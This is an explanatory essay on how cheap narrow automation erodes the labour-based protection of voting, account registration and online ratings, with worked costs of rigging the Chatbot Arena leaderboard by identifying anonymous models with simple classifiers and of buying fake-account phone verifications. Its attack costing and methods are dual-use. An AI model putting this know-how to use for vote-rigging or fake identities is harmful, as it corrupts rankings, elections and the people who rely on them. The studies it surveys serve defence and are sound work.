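# How narrow AI can undermine voting, Sybil resistance and online reputation without general intelligence

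## Trust systems and the effort that protects them

A trust system is a procedure that lets strangers rely on a count, an identity or a score. Elections, account registers and rating sites are examples. Nobody who reads an election result has met all the voters, and few people who buy a kettle online know anyone who owns that model, so both have to rely on a procedure. Cheating once is often easy, but cheating often enough to change the result takes a lot of tedious work, and most would-be cheats have neither the time nor the money. This is part of what makes the procedure reliable. Since the 2010s, several writers on law, security and technology have warned that automation can remove this obstacle. If software that does one task cheaply is enough to remove it, these systems could be seriously harmed before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of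 the mental work people can.

### What a cheat would have to do ten thousand times

At a polling station, a clerk finds the voter's name on a list, crosses it off and hands over a ballot paper. If the clerk doesn't ask for identification, one person may well get away with voting in a neighbour's name. But casting 10,000 false votes takes 10,000 appearances, each in the name of a registered voter who hasn't turned up yet. If each appearance takes half an hour, including travel and queueing, the total is 5,000 hours, all on polling day. If the polls are open for 13 hours, about 385 people would have to vote non-stop from opening to close and keep quiet about it afterwards.

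Many websites and some online votes allow one account per person. Opening a second account may take only a spare email address, but opening ten thousand takes ten thousand sets of contact details and plausible profiles, and then enough activity on each account to pass for a separate person. At ten minutes each, the sign-ups alone would take one person 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party gains undue influence by operating many identities that appear to be separate people. Sybil resistance is the degree to which a system stops or limits such attacks.

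A seller's star rating is an average, so the number of fake ratings needed to raise it depends on how many honest ratings the seller already has. A seller with 1,000 ratings that average 3.5 stars needs 2,000 fake five-star ratings to reach 4.5. Someone who offers this service to five such sellers has to write 10,000 reviews, and the reviews can't all be the same because a site can find copies with a simple search.

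The minutes here are guesses, and labour is only part of the cost of an attack. But other guesses would still show that each system can tolerate a little cheating because cheating on a large scale would take an exhausting amount of work.

### Effort, keys, presence and punishment

This kind of protection is an inefficiency-based defence. It relies on the labour, time or money needed to attack at scale, which make cheating slow but not impossible. One way to distinguish it from other defences is to imagine that labour costs nothing. A digital signature would still be secure because it depends on a secret key, and ten thousand free assistants without the key could not forge it any more easily than one could. Physical presence also holds up well because software cannot appear in person, so polling stations keep most of their protection against false voters, whatever happens to the other stages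 of an election.

AI makes punishment less likely even when the penalties stay the same. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) point out that nobody can punish or deter an attacker without identifying them first, and they expect AI to make this harder by letting people act anonymously and at a distance. Automation also removes witnesses. Any of the 385 false voters might confess, but an attacker who uses a program needs no accomplices.

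Institutions can replace one kind of protection with another. Since March 2026 the accountancy body ACCA has held its session exams at test centres wherever centres exist, citing concerns about the security of remote exams. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) gives this as an example of how institutions are responding to AI. The change means that honest candidates who used to sit the exam at home now have to travel.

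*Desirable Inefficiency*, by Ohm and Frankle, describes computer systems that designers deliberately made slow or wasteful to protect fairness or trust. One stock exchange sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, adding a delay of 350 microseconds that reduces the fastest traders' advantage. The Bitcoin protocol makes participants use computing power on otherwise useless problems. An iPhone locks for longer after each wrong passcode; without that delay, a patient thief could try all ten thousand four-digit codes in a day or two. In these examples the attacker needs waiting time or computing power, and a program that writes fluent reviews reduces neither requirement. Defences that require human labour from an attacker are the most exposed to AI.

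Often nobody designed the friction that protects a trust system. The blogger TheZvi, in *Levels of Friction*, calls it "load bearing". For instance, a shop can grant refunds with little checking because asking for one is a nuisance and most people who bother have a real complaint. The shop's managers may never notice how much they depend on the nuisance until somebody writes a program that files the requests. That program would be narrow automation, meaning software that does one task well enough to replace the human labour in an attack, whether or not the model behind it can do other things.

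### From speeding tickets to cover letters

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) describe how this kind of accidental protection shields citizens from the state, using speeding tickets as an example. An officer with a radar gun stops a few drivers and misses or forgives the rest. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that a system that sampled a car's speed continuously could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a commuting route where at most two police cars stood on a given day. The two cases differed only in the effort needed to enforce the speed limit, and legislators had probably written the law on the assumption that this effort would stay high. Hartzog and colleagues conclude that whoever automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should preserve inefficiency at another,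 for example by keeping a human decision in the process.

The parallel with elections and ratings is loose. In the traffic case the police are the ones who gain from free labour, and the paper argues for human slowness partly because it leaves room for judgement and leniency. But the case does show that a rule can depend on human effort that its text never mentions.

Brundage and colleagues examined deliberate attacks in a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead. They call an AI system "efficient" if, once trained, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it complete the task many more times. Face recognition is their example of both, because a finished system can watch many camera feeds for much less than human analysts would be paid. Neither property requires a broad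 range of abilities.

Brundage and colleagues argued that attackers usually have to choose between reach and quality. A crude fraudulent email sent to millions of people is profitable despite a very low success rate. A message tailored to one victim works better, but it takes research and skilled writing. Automation reduces this trade-off. The same applies to the seller's reviews, where ten thousand copies take little effort but are easy to spot, and ten thousand different texts used to take a lot of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more attackers, more frequent attacks and more targets worth attacking. They thought AI might play a central role in security well before it could outperform people at everything. This was a forecast, since in 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they added that such attacks would be hard to tell from human labour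 or simple automation.

In a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci extended the argument from attacks to proof in general. In the abstract of the talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, Tufekci argues that societies have used difficulty as a mechanism of proof. Something hard to produce is evidence of effort, of sincerity, or simply that a human made it, and AI destroys that evidence by making such things easy to generate. Tufekci attributes this to "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", systems that may be less clever than a person but are cheap, fast and widely available, and argues that they can do great damage long before AGI arrives, if it ever does. In a February 2025 lecture at MIT, covered in the student newspaper The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), Tufekci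 gave the example of job applications. The time they took used to filter out people who did not much want the job.

The historical part of Tufekci's case is the weaker part. The abstract attributes Europe's wars of religion to the upheaval that followed the printing press, but those wars had other causes too, and the comparison gives no way to tell how much the press contributed. Ingram, citing The Atlantic, writes in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* that one listener in the hall said he and others already knew of the concerns Tufekci raised. Tufekci answered that people in the field seemed to talk mostly about mass unemployment or human extinction.

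*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for one-off digital work, and scored how closely each one fitted the job post. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in the asking price, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, better tailoring went with less effort.

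Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers' other visible characteristics, including reputation on the platform, were little help because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. These figures are modeled estimates of what would happen in one marketplace if the signal were lost completely, not measurements of what has already happened. The signal can fail without an attack if thousands of ordinary applicants start using a convenient tool.

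A partial fall in cost can make some people work harder. *AI and the Market for Signals* presents an economic model in which workers can show their worth through their own effort or buy AI output that looks the same to an employer. When weaker workers buy it, they raise the standard that everyone else must beat, so the most able workers work harder than before unless the AI output is very cheap. An employer who watched only the strongest applicants might think the old test still worked well.

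When writing takes little effort, institutions that relied on that effort to limit submissions can be flooded. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe several cases in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026). The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, and newspapers, courts and lawmakers now face the same problem. Schneier and Sanders do not want to restore all of that effort. Rich people could always hire a writer, and a tool that helps ordinary citizens write to legislators does some good, even though lobbyists can use it to pass off many letters as the views of separate people.

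### Three meanings of "does not require general intelligence"

Much of this evidence involves language models, which can do many kinds of task, so the phrase "does not require general intelligence" needs defining. In the strictest sense, it means that developers trained the tool for a single task and it can do nothing else. In a looser sense, it means that the attacker uses a general-purpose model for just one task. The phrase can also refer to autonomy, meaning that a person chooses the target and plans the campaign, and no software pursues a goal of its own. An attack can meet one of these conditions without meeting them all.

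The labels "narrow" and "general-purpose" are a poor guide to the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function, and lists image and video generators as examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts a similar definition and gives self-driving cars as an example of narrow systems. A deepfake is synthetic video, image or audio that imitates a real person or presents an invented one as real. By these definitions, a deepfake from a commercial video generator comes from general-purpose AI, while a similar one from a dedicated face-swapping program does not.

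A pro-Russian campaign in France used general-purpose AI for a single task, rewriting existing news with a political slant. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. Their tests support an earlier attribution of the text to the Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download, and suggest that Mistral models were also used. In 238 articles (about 9%) across 50 of the sites, the operators had published fragments of the model's instructions or its comments on them. One article still contained a ten-point checklist confirming, among other things, that the text condemned President Macron and spoke favourably of Putin. Evidently nobody had proofread it, which suggests that little human labour went into each piece.

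The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that use tools such as web browsers and memory to pursue goals with much less human oversight. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish true swarms, in which many agents coordinate and adapt, from AI-assisted writing and centrally managed networks of invented personas. As of October 2026, they saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first.

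Attackers in 2026 can rent general-purpose models, and will often do so even where a simpler tool would work. The tool used in an attack therefore sets only an upper limit on the capability the attack required. To judge what each attack requires, we should look for the least capable tool that anyone has shown to be enough.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small language models on ordinary hardware are enough to produce coherent political messages in the voice of an invented persona, without human involvement. The paper does not show that such models can keep thousands of accounts active on a platform that polices fake ones, or change anyone's vote. Schroeder and colleagues note that the models' use in coordinated real-world campaigns remains untested.

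### A claim that evidence could count against

This test makes the central claim falsifiable. The claim is that, for at least some trust systems people depend on, a tool with neither broad abilities nor goals of its own can remove the labour that kept large-scale cheating rare. Attackers can then change a count, pass off false identities or shift a score, and do serious harm before the operators put another defence in place. The claim does not depend on whether a more general system might one day take over.

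The claim fails for a given system if the automated step was never the main obstacle to an attack. For example, ten thousand fluent profiles achieve little if each needs its own phone number and phone numbers stay expensive. The claim also fails if simple tools keep failing and only an agent that can plan and recover from its mistakes succeeds. It looks doubtful if cheap tools circulate for years and produce only junk that staff can remove, without changing any results.

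Email has stayed usable for decades even though sending a message costs almost nothing, which is a reason to doubt that trust systems will collapse. Brundage and colleagues credit large providers, which can use data from all their users to improve a single filter. Clarkesworld also reopened to submissions, saying it had an adequate way to separate human stories from machine-written ones, though Schneier and Sanders add that no one knows how long it will keep working.

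## What an attack costs, worked through on an AI leaderboard

Junk email costs very little to send, but it isn't free. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley points out that if it were, spam would swamp all other traffic. So even when software can replace the labour in an attack, whether the attack is worthwhile also depends on the attacker's other costs. Two studies of a website that ranks AI models by public vote let us add up most of the cost of attacking it.

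### When cheating at scale pays

Someone who cheats for money has a reason to go ahead if

gain > fixed cost + (cost per action × number of actions) + expected penalty

The gain is an average over all attempts, including failures. The fixed cost is whatever the attacker pays for only once, such as writing a program. An action is a single fake sign-up, vote or review. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would then lose.

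The 10,000 accounts in the earlier example needed 1,667 hours of work. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, they cost $16,670, or $1.67 each. If a program cost $2,000 to write and one cent per account to run, the same accounts would cost $2,100. For only 100 accounts, labour would cost $167 and the program $2,001. At these invented prices, the program becomes cheaper at about 1,200 accounts. Automation therefore helps with large attacks that the cost of labour used to prevent, but does little for someone who wants only a few accounts.

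Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Phishing emails are the standard example. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes some work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This may work now and then, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An earlier paper by Herley, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, uses the distinction to explain why so few internet users seem to come to harm each year, although many neglect basic precautions.

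Attackers face other obstacles that cheap labour doesn't remove. They have to find victims worth attacking. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Attackers also have to turn stolen access into money, which is often the hardest part. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. An attack that reaches millions of people is also easy to notice, so it alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

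Someone who wants to rig a ranking doesn't need to search for victims, because there is only one target and everyone knows where it is. They still face the other two problems.

### Convincing and cheap at the same time

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between an attack's reach and its quality. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that AI agents have now removed it. The paper describes agents that research victims, invent personas and keep up conversations with thousands of people at once, which in Herley's terms would make a non-scalable attack scalable. It also applies the argument to reputation. A long record of good conduct used to suggest that someone had put years into it, but agents could build such records in bulk. The paper proposes that systems allow, delay or limit an action according to its risk, regardless of who appears to be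 behind it.

The paper makes an argument without running an experiment. It cites $16 billion in internet-crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024, a third more than the year before, but AI's share can't be worked out from that total. Zafar and colleagues also mention businesses that sell access to phone numbers for fake accounts, without saying what a number costs. Without prices, it's hard to tell whether the trade-off has disappeared or only weakened.

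In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) makes a similar argument about fraud but assumes less capable technology. Researching one victim may take a person hours or days and cost hundreds of dollars, while a language model could do it for a tiny fraction of that. Carlini thought that large-scale phishing would not need models much better than those of March 2025, and that the damage would come from scale rather than intelligence. Carlini also worked on the first of the two leaderboard studies, where the attack needed only a tool far simpler than a language model.

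### Who wrote this answer?

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare AI chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly selected models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Only then does the site reveal the models' names. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. If models i and j have ratings Q_i and Q_j, the chance that i beats j is

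1 / (1 + e^(−(Q_i − Q_j)/s))

where s sets the scale. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

Anonymity is an important protection for the site. Someone who wants to promote a particular model has to work out whether that model wrote either answer, which would be slow and difficult for a person. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested whether software could do it cheaply. They took 200 prompts of each of eight types and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For each combination of prompt and target model, they trained a classifier on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

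The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. It ignores word order, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weighted counts to estimate the probability that the target model wrote the answer. On ordinary English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models in the main comparison, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompts in other languages or about maths and coding often worked better, and well-chosen prompts raised accuracy above 95% for most models. Even using only the length of the answer gave 63% to 78% accuracy. The attacker chooses the question and has a short list of suspects, which are two advantages over someone trying to identify the human author of an anonymous text.

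A classifier with 95% accuracy in tests could still be wrong most of the time when it reports the target model on the live site. Half the answers in the tests came from the target, but on a site with more than a hundred models, the target appears in only one or two contests out of a hundred. If the classifier wrongly reports the target in 5% of the others, most of its reports will be false. These errors made little difference in a simulation that moved the lowest-ranked model up 50 places. The attack needed 80,000 interactions with a perfect classifier and 100,000 with one that was 90% accurate.

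The simulations used about 1.67 million real votes from the site's history. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, and the attacker votes only when the classifier identifies the target model. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, about 0.2% of the total, but it took 206,000 interactions because the attacker had to keep submitting prompts until the model appeared. Lifting it by one place took 322 votes and 18,000 interactions. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked one rose four places with 381 votes.

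At one minute each, 206,000 interactions would take a person 3,433 hours, or about 20 months of full-time work. That person would also need a way to recognise the model.

### From $440 to $453,000

Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack into a formula:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the detector

The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. The detector is the set of trained classifiers, and nearly all of its cost comes from collecting sample answers. Fifty answers of 512 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) cost at most 12.8 cents from a commercial model and 4.6 cents from an open one. For ten commercial and twenty open models, that is about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts in an attacker's collection. On a site with no defences, one account could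 submit all the actions almost for free, so $440 would be nearly the whole cost of the attack.

Now suppose that the site allows 100 actions per account and that accounts cost $0.26 each. The attacker needs 2,060 accounts, which cost about $536. The limit roughly doubles the attacker's bill, which stays below $1,000. The next section looks at what accounts really cost.

Huang and colleagues also proposed that the site reject votes on previously used prompts or give them less weight. Each action would then need a new prompt with its own classifier, at about $2.20 per action, so 206,000 actions would cost about $453,000.

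| Rules on the site | Accounts | Actions | Detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | almost nothing | almost nothing | $440 | $440 |
| 100 actions per account | $536 | almost nothing | $440 | $976 |
| 100 actions per account and a new prompt each time | $536 | $453,200 | included in actions | $453,736 |

The attack needed very little intelligence. The classifier has no general abilities and ignores word order, but in the simulations it was enough to remove the labour of recognising a model thousands of times. The proposed defence is also simple. The new rule multiplies the attacker's bill by more than 450, and the site doesn't have to get better at spotting cheats because it only needs a way to check whether a prompt is new.

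But the barrier could shrink as AI gets cheaper. Carlini notes that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. If the $2.20 also fell 100-fold, the total in the last row would be about $5,100. The $2.20 might not fall that far, because the attacker has to collect answers from the models on the leaderboard, which include the newest and most expensive ones.

### A classifier that works on any prompt

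The rule also assumes the attacker needs a new classifier for every prompt, and the second study casts doubt on that. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapted RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to recognise which of 25 models wrote an answer. Training took a few hours on two high-end graphics processors. The classifier chose the right model about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen. When they tested it on answers from three of the models on the real site, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers to new prompts.

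Such a classifier turns most of the $2.20 per action back into a fixed cost. The attacker still has to find new prompts, but no longer has to buy sample answers for each one. RoBERTa is more sophisticated than a word count, but the adapted version is still a narrow tool that only identifies the model.

Min and colleagues also found a way to waste fewer votes. Because the site fits all the ratings together, a vote can help the target model even when the target isn't in the contest, for example by making the model just above it lose to a third model. In their idealised tests, where the attacker always knew which models were answering, 20,000 votes lifted a target by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only for the target. A few hundred votes were sometimes enough to improve a ranking. These counts include every contest the attacker enters, so they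 correspond to Huang and colleagues' interactions, not their votes.

However, Min and colleagues mostly promoted models well below the top, and one of their main examples started in 92nd place, so the results don't mean that a few hundred votes could put a model in first place. In their most realistic simulation, an attacker with access to past votes raised a model five places on average, and one who saw only the public ratings raised it three. That simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 votes, a small fraction of the full record.

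Both teams tested ways of catching the attacker. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack method, but an attacker can get round this by varying the votes. When they discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, their best attack methods still gained at least six places. Comparing each user's votes with the normal pattern caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but missed those who copied the public ranking.

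Huang and colleagues suggested that the site add small random errors to the ranking it publishes, to expose cheats who copy it when they vote. Larger errors catch more cheats but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

### Motives, and what has happened since

Huang and colleagues told the site about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its staff on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on voting speed and checks for suspicious users, so the $440 figure applies to a less protected site than the real one. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In the paper, the site said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful attacker's votes would look like ordinary ones. An anonymous internet user claims to have rigged the ranking to win bets, and the site responded that its defences would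 have stopped this. Neither claim has been verified.

Mousterou (2025) describes one such bet on Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, which used the leaderboard to decide which company had the top AI model on 31 January 2025. At the 3 January odds of 13%, a $1,000 bet on ChatGPT would have paid about $7,700 if it won. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, lifting the second-ranked model to first took 45,000 interactions. With the assumptions used in the table, that costs $557 under the account limit and about $99,000 if every prompt has to be new. If the gap between the models had been the same in January as in the simulation, a bettor with $1,000 on ChatGPT could have made about $6,100 in the first case and would have lost about $92,000 in the second.

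The company that owns a model has a different motive, because a high ranking is good publicity, and its costs are lower. Huang and colleagues point out that a company can record everything its model writes and check each answer on the site against that record. It could also hide a statistical watermark in the text. Either method identifies its model without a separate classifier, even when every prompt is new. A rule requiring new prompts, though the most effective against outsiders, would therefore do little to stop these companies, which may have the most to gain.

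The site is now called Arena. Under a policy Arena (2026) last updated in April, a publicly released model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard. The minimum stops a handful of early votes from deciding a rating, but the rating of a new model with a few thousand votes would probably still be easier to move than that of an established one. Arena's *Our Response*, a reply to critics of the leaderboard, says the site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. An attacker would therefore be shown a leading model sooner and need fewer interactions than the simulations suggest.

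Very small numbers of votes can also change a ranking without any cheating. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that a different group, also led by a researcher named Huang, could change which model came first by removing 0.003% of the ratings. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, they had to remove 2.74%. The researchers chose which votes to remove after seeing all of them. An attacker who can only add votes can't do that, so 0.003% is not an estimate of what an attack needs. The result does suggest that the top models were almost level, and that a few votes added at the right moment might be enough to change their order.

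### Where the arithmetic breaks down

This kind of cost model can't predict what attackers will do if they aren't after money. Herley leaves them out, and the "gain" side of the condition may have no sensible dollar value for them. Someone who wants to embarrass a rival or discredit a ranking might willingly spend $10,000 for no financial return.

The formula also omits how a defence would affect honest users. Many people will ask a chatbot the same common questions, and under the new-prompt rule their votes would count for less or not at all. Huang and colleagues add that people may use the site differently once they have to log in. The ranking would then be harder to rig but might reflect ordinary use less well.

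The most serious gap is the missing penalty. The formula adds up the price of the accounts as if the site could catch them only one at a time. Suppose each of the 2,060 accounts has a 0.1% chance of detection. If the site removes only the accounts it catches, the attacker loses about two, worth 52 cents. But accounts run by one program often share traits, such as when they signed up or how they vote. If finding one leads the site to all the others, and the site then cancels their votes, the attack succeeds only if every account escapes detection. The chance of that is 0.999 to the power of 2,060, or about 13%. The attacker would need about eight attempts on average, and the site would learn more from each failure about what to look for. If the chance of detection is 1% per account, the chance of success falls to about one in a billion.

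## Fake identities and the price of an account

The leaderboard calculation assumed that an account costs $0.26. The actual price ranges from a few cents to several dollars, depending on the country and the website. Price matters because a website usually can't directly tell whether two accounts belong to two people, so it can only make a second account cost something. A 2002 proof shows that strangers on a network can't do much better unless they all trust some central authority.

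### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack*, the Microsoft researcher John Douceur considered a network whose members know each other only through messages. Honest members present one identity each, but an attacker may present many. If no authority vouches for anyone, a member can either test newcomers directly or accept those that existing members vouch for, and Douceur showed that both methods fail.

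A direct test has to be a task that one participant couldn't do for two identities at once. For example, the tester can send each newcomer a random number and ask for extra digits that, when combined with it and run through a hash function, give a result ending in a set number of binary zeros. A hash function scrambles data unpredictably, so the newcomer can only find the digits by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the average work, while the tester can check any answer with a single calculation.

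The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 newcomers at once. A bigger problem arises if newcomers can take the test at different times, because the attacker can then solve one puzzle, register an identity and start on the next. At one minute per puzzle, even the weakest computer could register 1,440 identities every day. Tests of storage space can avoid this, because the tester can keep asking to see parts of the stored data, but then honest members also have to give up most of their disk space.

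Vouching gives an attacker more ways to get fake identities accepted. Suppose a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it. An attacker with three accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. An attacker with one weak computer can also get many identities accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. In a network of 9,000 honest members, the attacker could divide them into 3,000 groups of three and present a different identity to each group, so that each identity would have three honest members vouching for it.

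To prevent this, all members would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test every newcomer at the same moment. Each newcomer would also need more members to vouch for them than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet these conditions.

The proof shows that only the attacker's resources limit the number of fake identities, not that each identity takes few resources to create. Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, people can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy to create". That limit is a defence based on inefficiency, and automation saves both time and energy.

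Douceur also pointed out that many systems implicitly depend on an authority, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses. An unrelated change in how that organisation works could remove their protection against fake identities. Websites that require a phone number depend on phone companies in much the same way. But a phone company only confirms that a number works, and one customer can have several numbers.

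### Counting computers or coins

Bitcoin avoids the problem by not counting identities. Under its proof-of-work rules, a participant's chance of adding the next entries to the shared record of payments is proportional to their computing power, so dividing the same machines among 1,000 identities gains nothing. Some other cryptocurrencies use proof of stake, where influence depends on how many coins a participant commits, and free labour is little help against either system.

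However, these systems measure wealth, so they don't work where each person should have one vote. A website could instead ask for a refundable deposit on each account. At $5, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would have to tie up $50,000, but the deposit would also deter honest visitors who couldn't spare the money or didn't want to pay. Websites more often use checks that take an honest visitor a few seconds.

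### When friendship is the limit

Another approach relies on friendships. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but a real person has to agree before a fake account can link to them. Researchers call a link between a real person and a fake account an "attack edge". If there are few attack edges, the fake accounts form a cluster that is only narrowly connected to everyone else.

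In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues describe two defences based on this idea, SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit. Both also assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk from friend to friend soon reaches a point that hardly depends on where it started. They found that 10 to 20 steps were enough for good mixing in three real networks, the largest with nearly a million members.

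If g attack edges connect n honest members to the fakes, a random walk of l steps from a typical honest member has at most a gl/n chance of reaching a fake. With a million honest members, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the limit is 2%, so most walks that start from honest members stay among them.

In SybilGuard, each member sends out one long route, and two members accept each other if their routes cross. Every member forwards routes by a fixed rule, so routes that enter along the same link follow the same path from then on. All the fakes' routes must pass through the attack edges, where they merge. After that they differ only in how many steps they have left, and SybilGuard allows one identity for each remaining length. The number of fakes accepted through one attack edge therefore can't exceed the length of a route.

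The length of SybilGuard's routes grows roughly in proportion to √n × log n, where n is the number of honest members. In a simulated network of a million members, SybilGuard let in nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge, so an attacker with 500 real friendships could outnumber the honest members. SybilLimit uses many short routes instead of a single long one. Its limit per attack edge grows only with log n and was about 10 in the simulation, so the attacker would need nearly 100,000 friendships. No defence that relies on fast mixing can improve on this by more than a factor of about log n.

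These defences require an attacker to win friendships as well as open accounts, and a 2011 experiment suggested that friendships were easy to win. For *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The programs were very simple, switching between active and dormant periods and posting text copied from the web. They sent 8,570 friend requests, and according to Adweek's *Beware*, users accepted 3,055 of them, or 36%. The acceptance rate reached 80% among people who already had friends in common with the bot. Facebook blocked only a fifth of the accounts, after users had reported them as spam.

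Each bot made about 30 friends. At that rate, in eight weeks, 17 bots could make the 500 friendships needed to overwhelm SybilGuard, and about 3,300 could make the 100,000 needed to overwhelm SybilLimit. The second figure is less certain because Facebook might well have noticed thousands of bots. Yu and colleagues had also specified that links should represent strong, real-world trust, which a Facebook friendship often doesn't. The experiment is therefore evidence against using these defences on an ordinary social network, but not against the mathematics behind them.

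Attackers had already broken the assumption on a much larger scale. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined about 660,000 fake accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had banned. Only 20% had a fake friend. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 links to each other and 9.8 million to real users, or roughly 155 real friends per fake. The links between fakes were mostly accidental, because the attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend and some of those were also fakes.

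Renren's real users were fairly careful, accepting 26% of requests from fakes compared with 79% of ordinary requests. But a program can keep sending requests, and one such program sold for $37. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) notes that existing algorithms are still usually based on the assumption that there are very few attack edges, the links between fake and real accounts. It proposes using refused requests as extra evidence. A modern chatbot might get more requests accepted by striking up a conversation first, which would weaken that evidence, but the 2011 studies don't show by how much.

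### What a phone number costs

Most large platforms send a code by text message to anyone who opens an account. Sellers help customers get around this check by running "SIM farms", with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, and charge for each code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

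The prices come from the sellers' listings. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. They rejected some sellers for hiding prices behind a login or because they seemed to be reselling other sellers' stock. The average gives more weight to verifications available in large numbers.

The differences between countries are large. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average prices for the year to July 2025 were:

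| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. An attacker can often avoid these prices by registering accounts in a cheaper country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and most readers won't know where it came from.

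A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference arose because platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, while physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per working account from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. The 2,060 accounts in the leaderboard example would then cost about $2,550 from the first seller, instead of $536. That increase of about $2,000 is far smaller than the $453,000 that the new-prompt rule might add.

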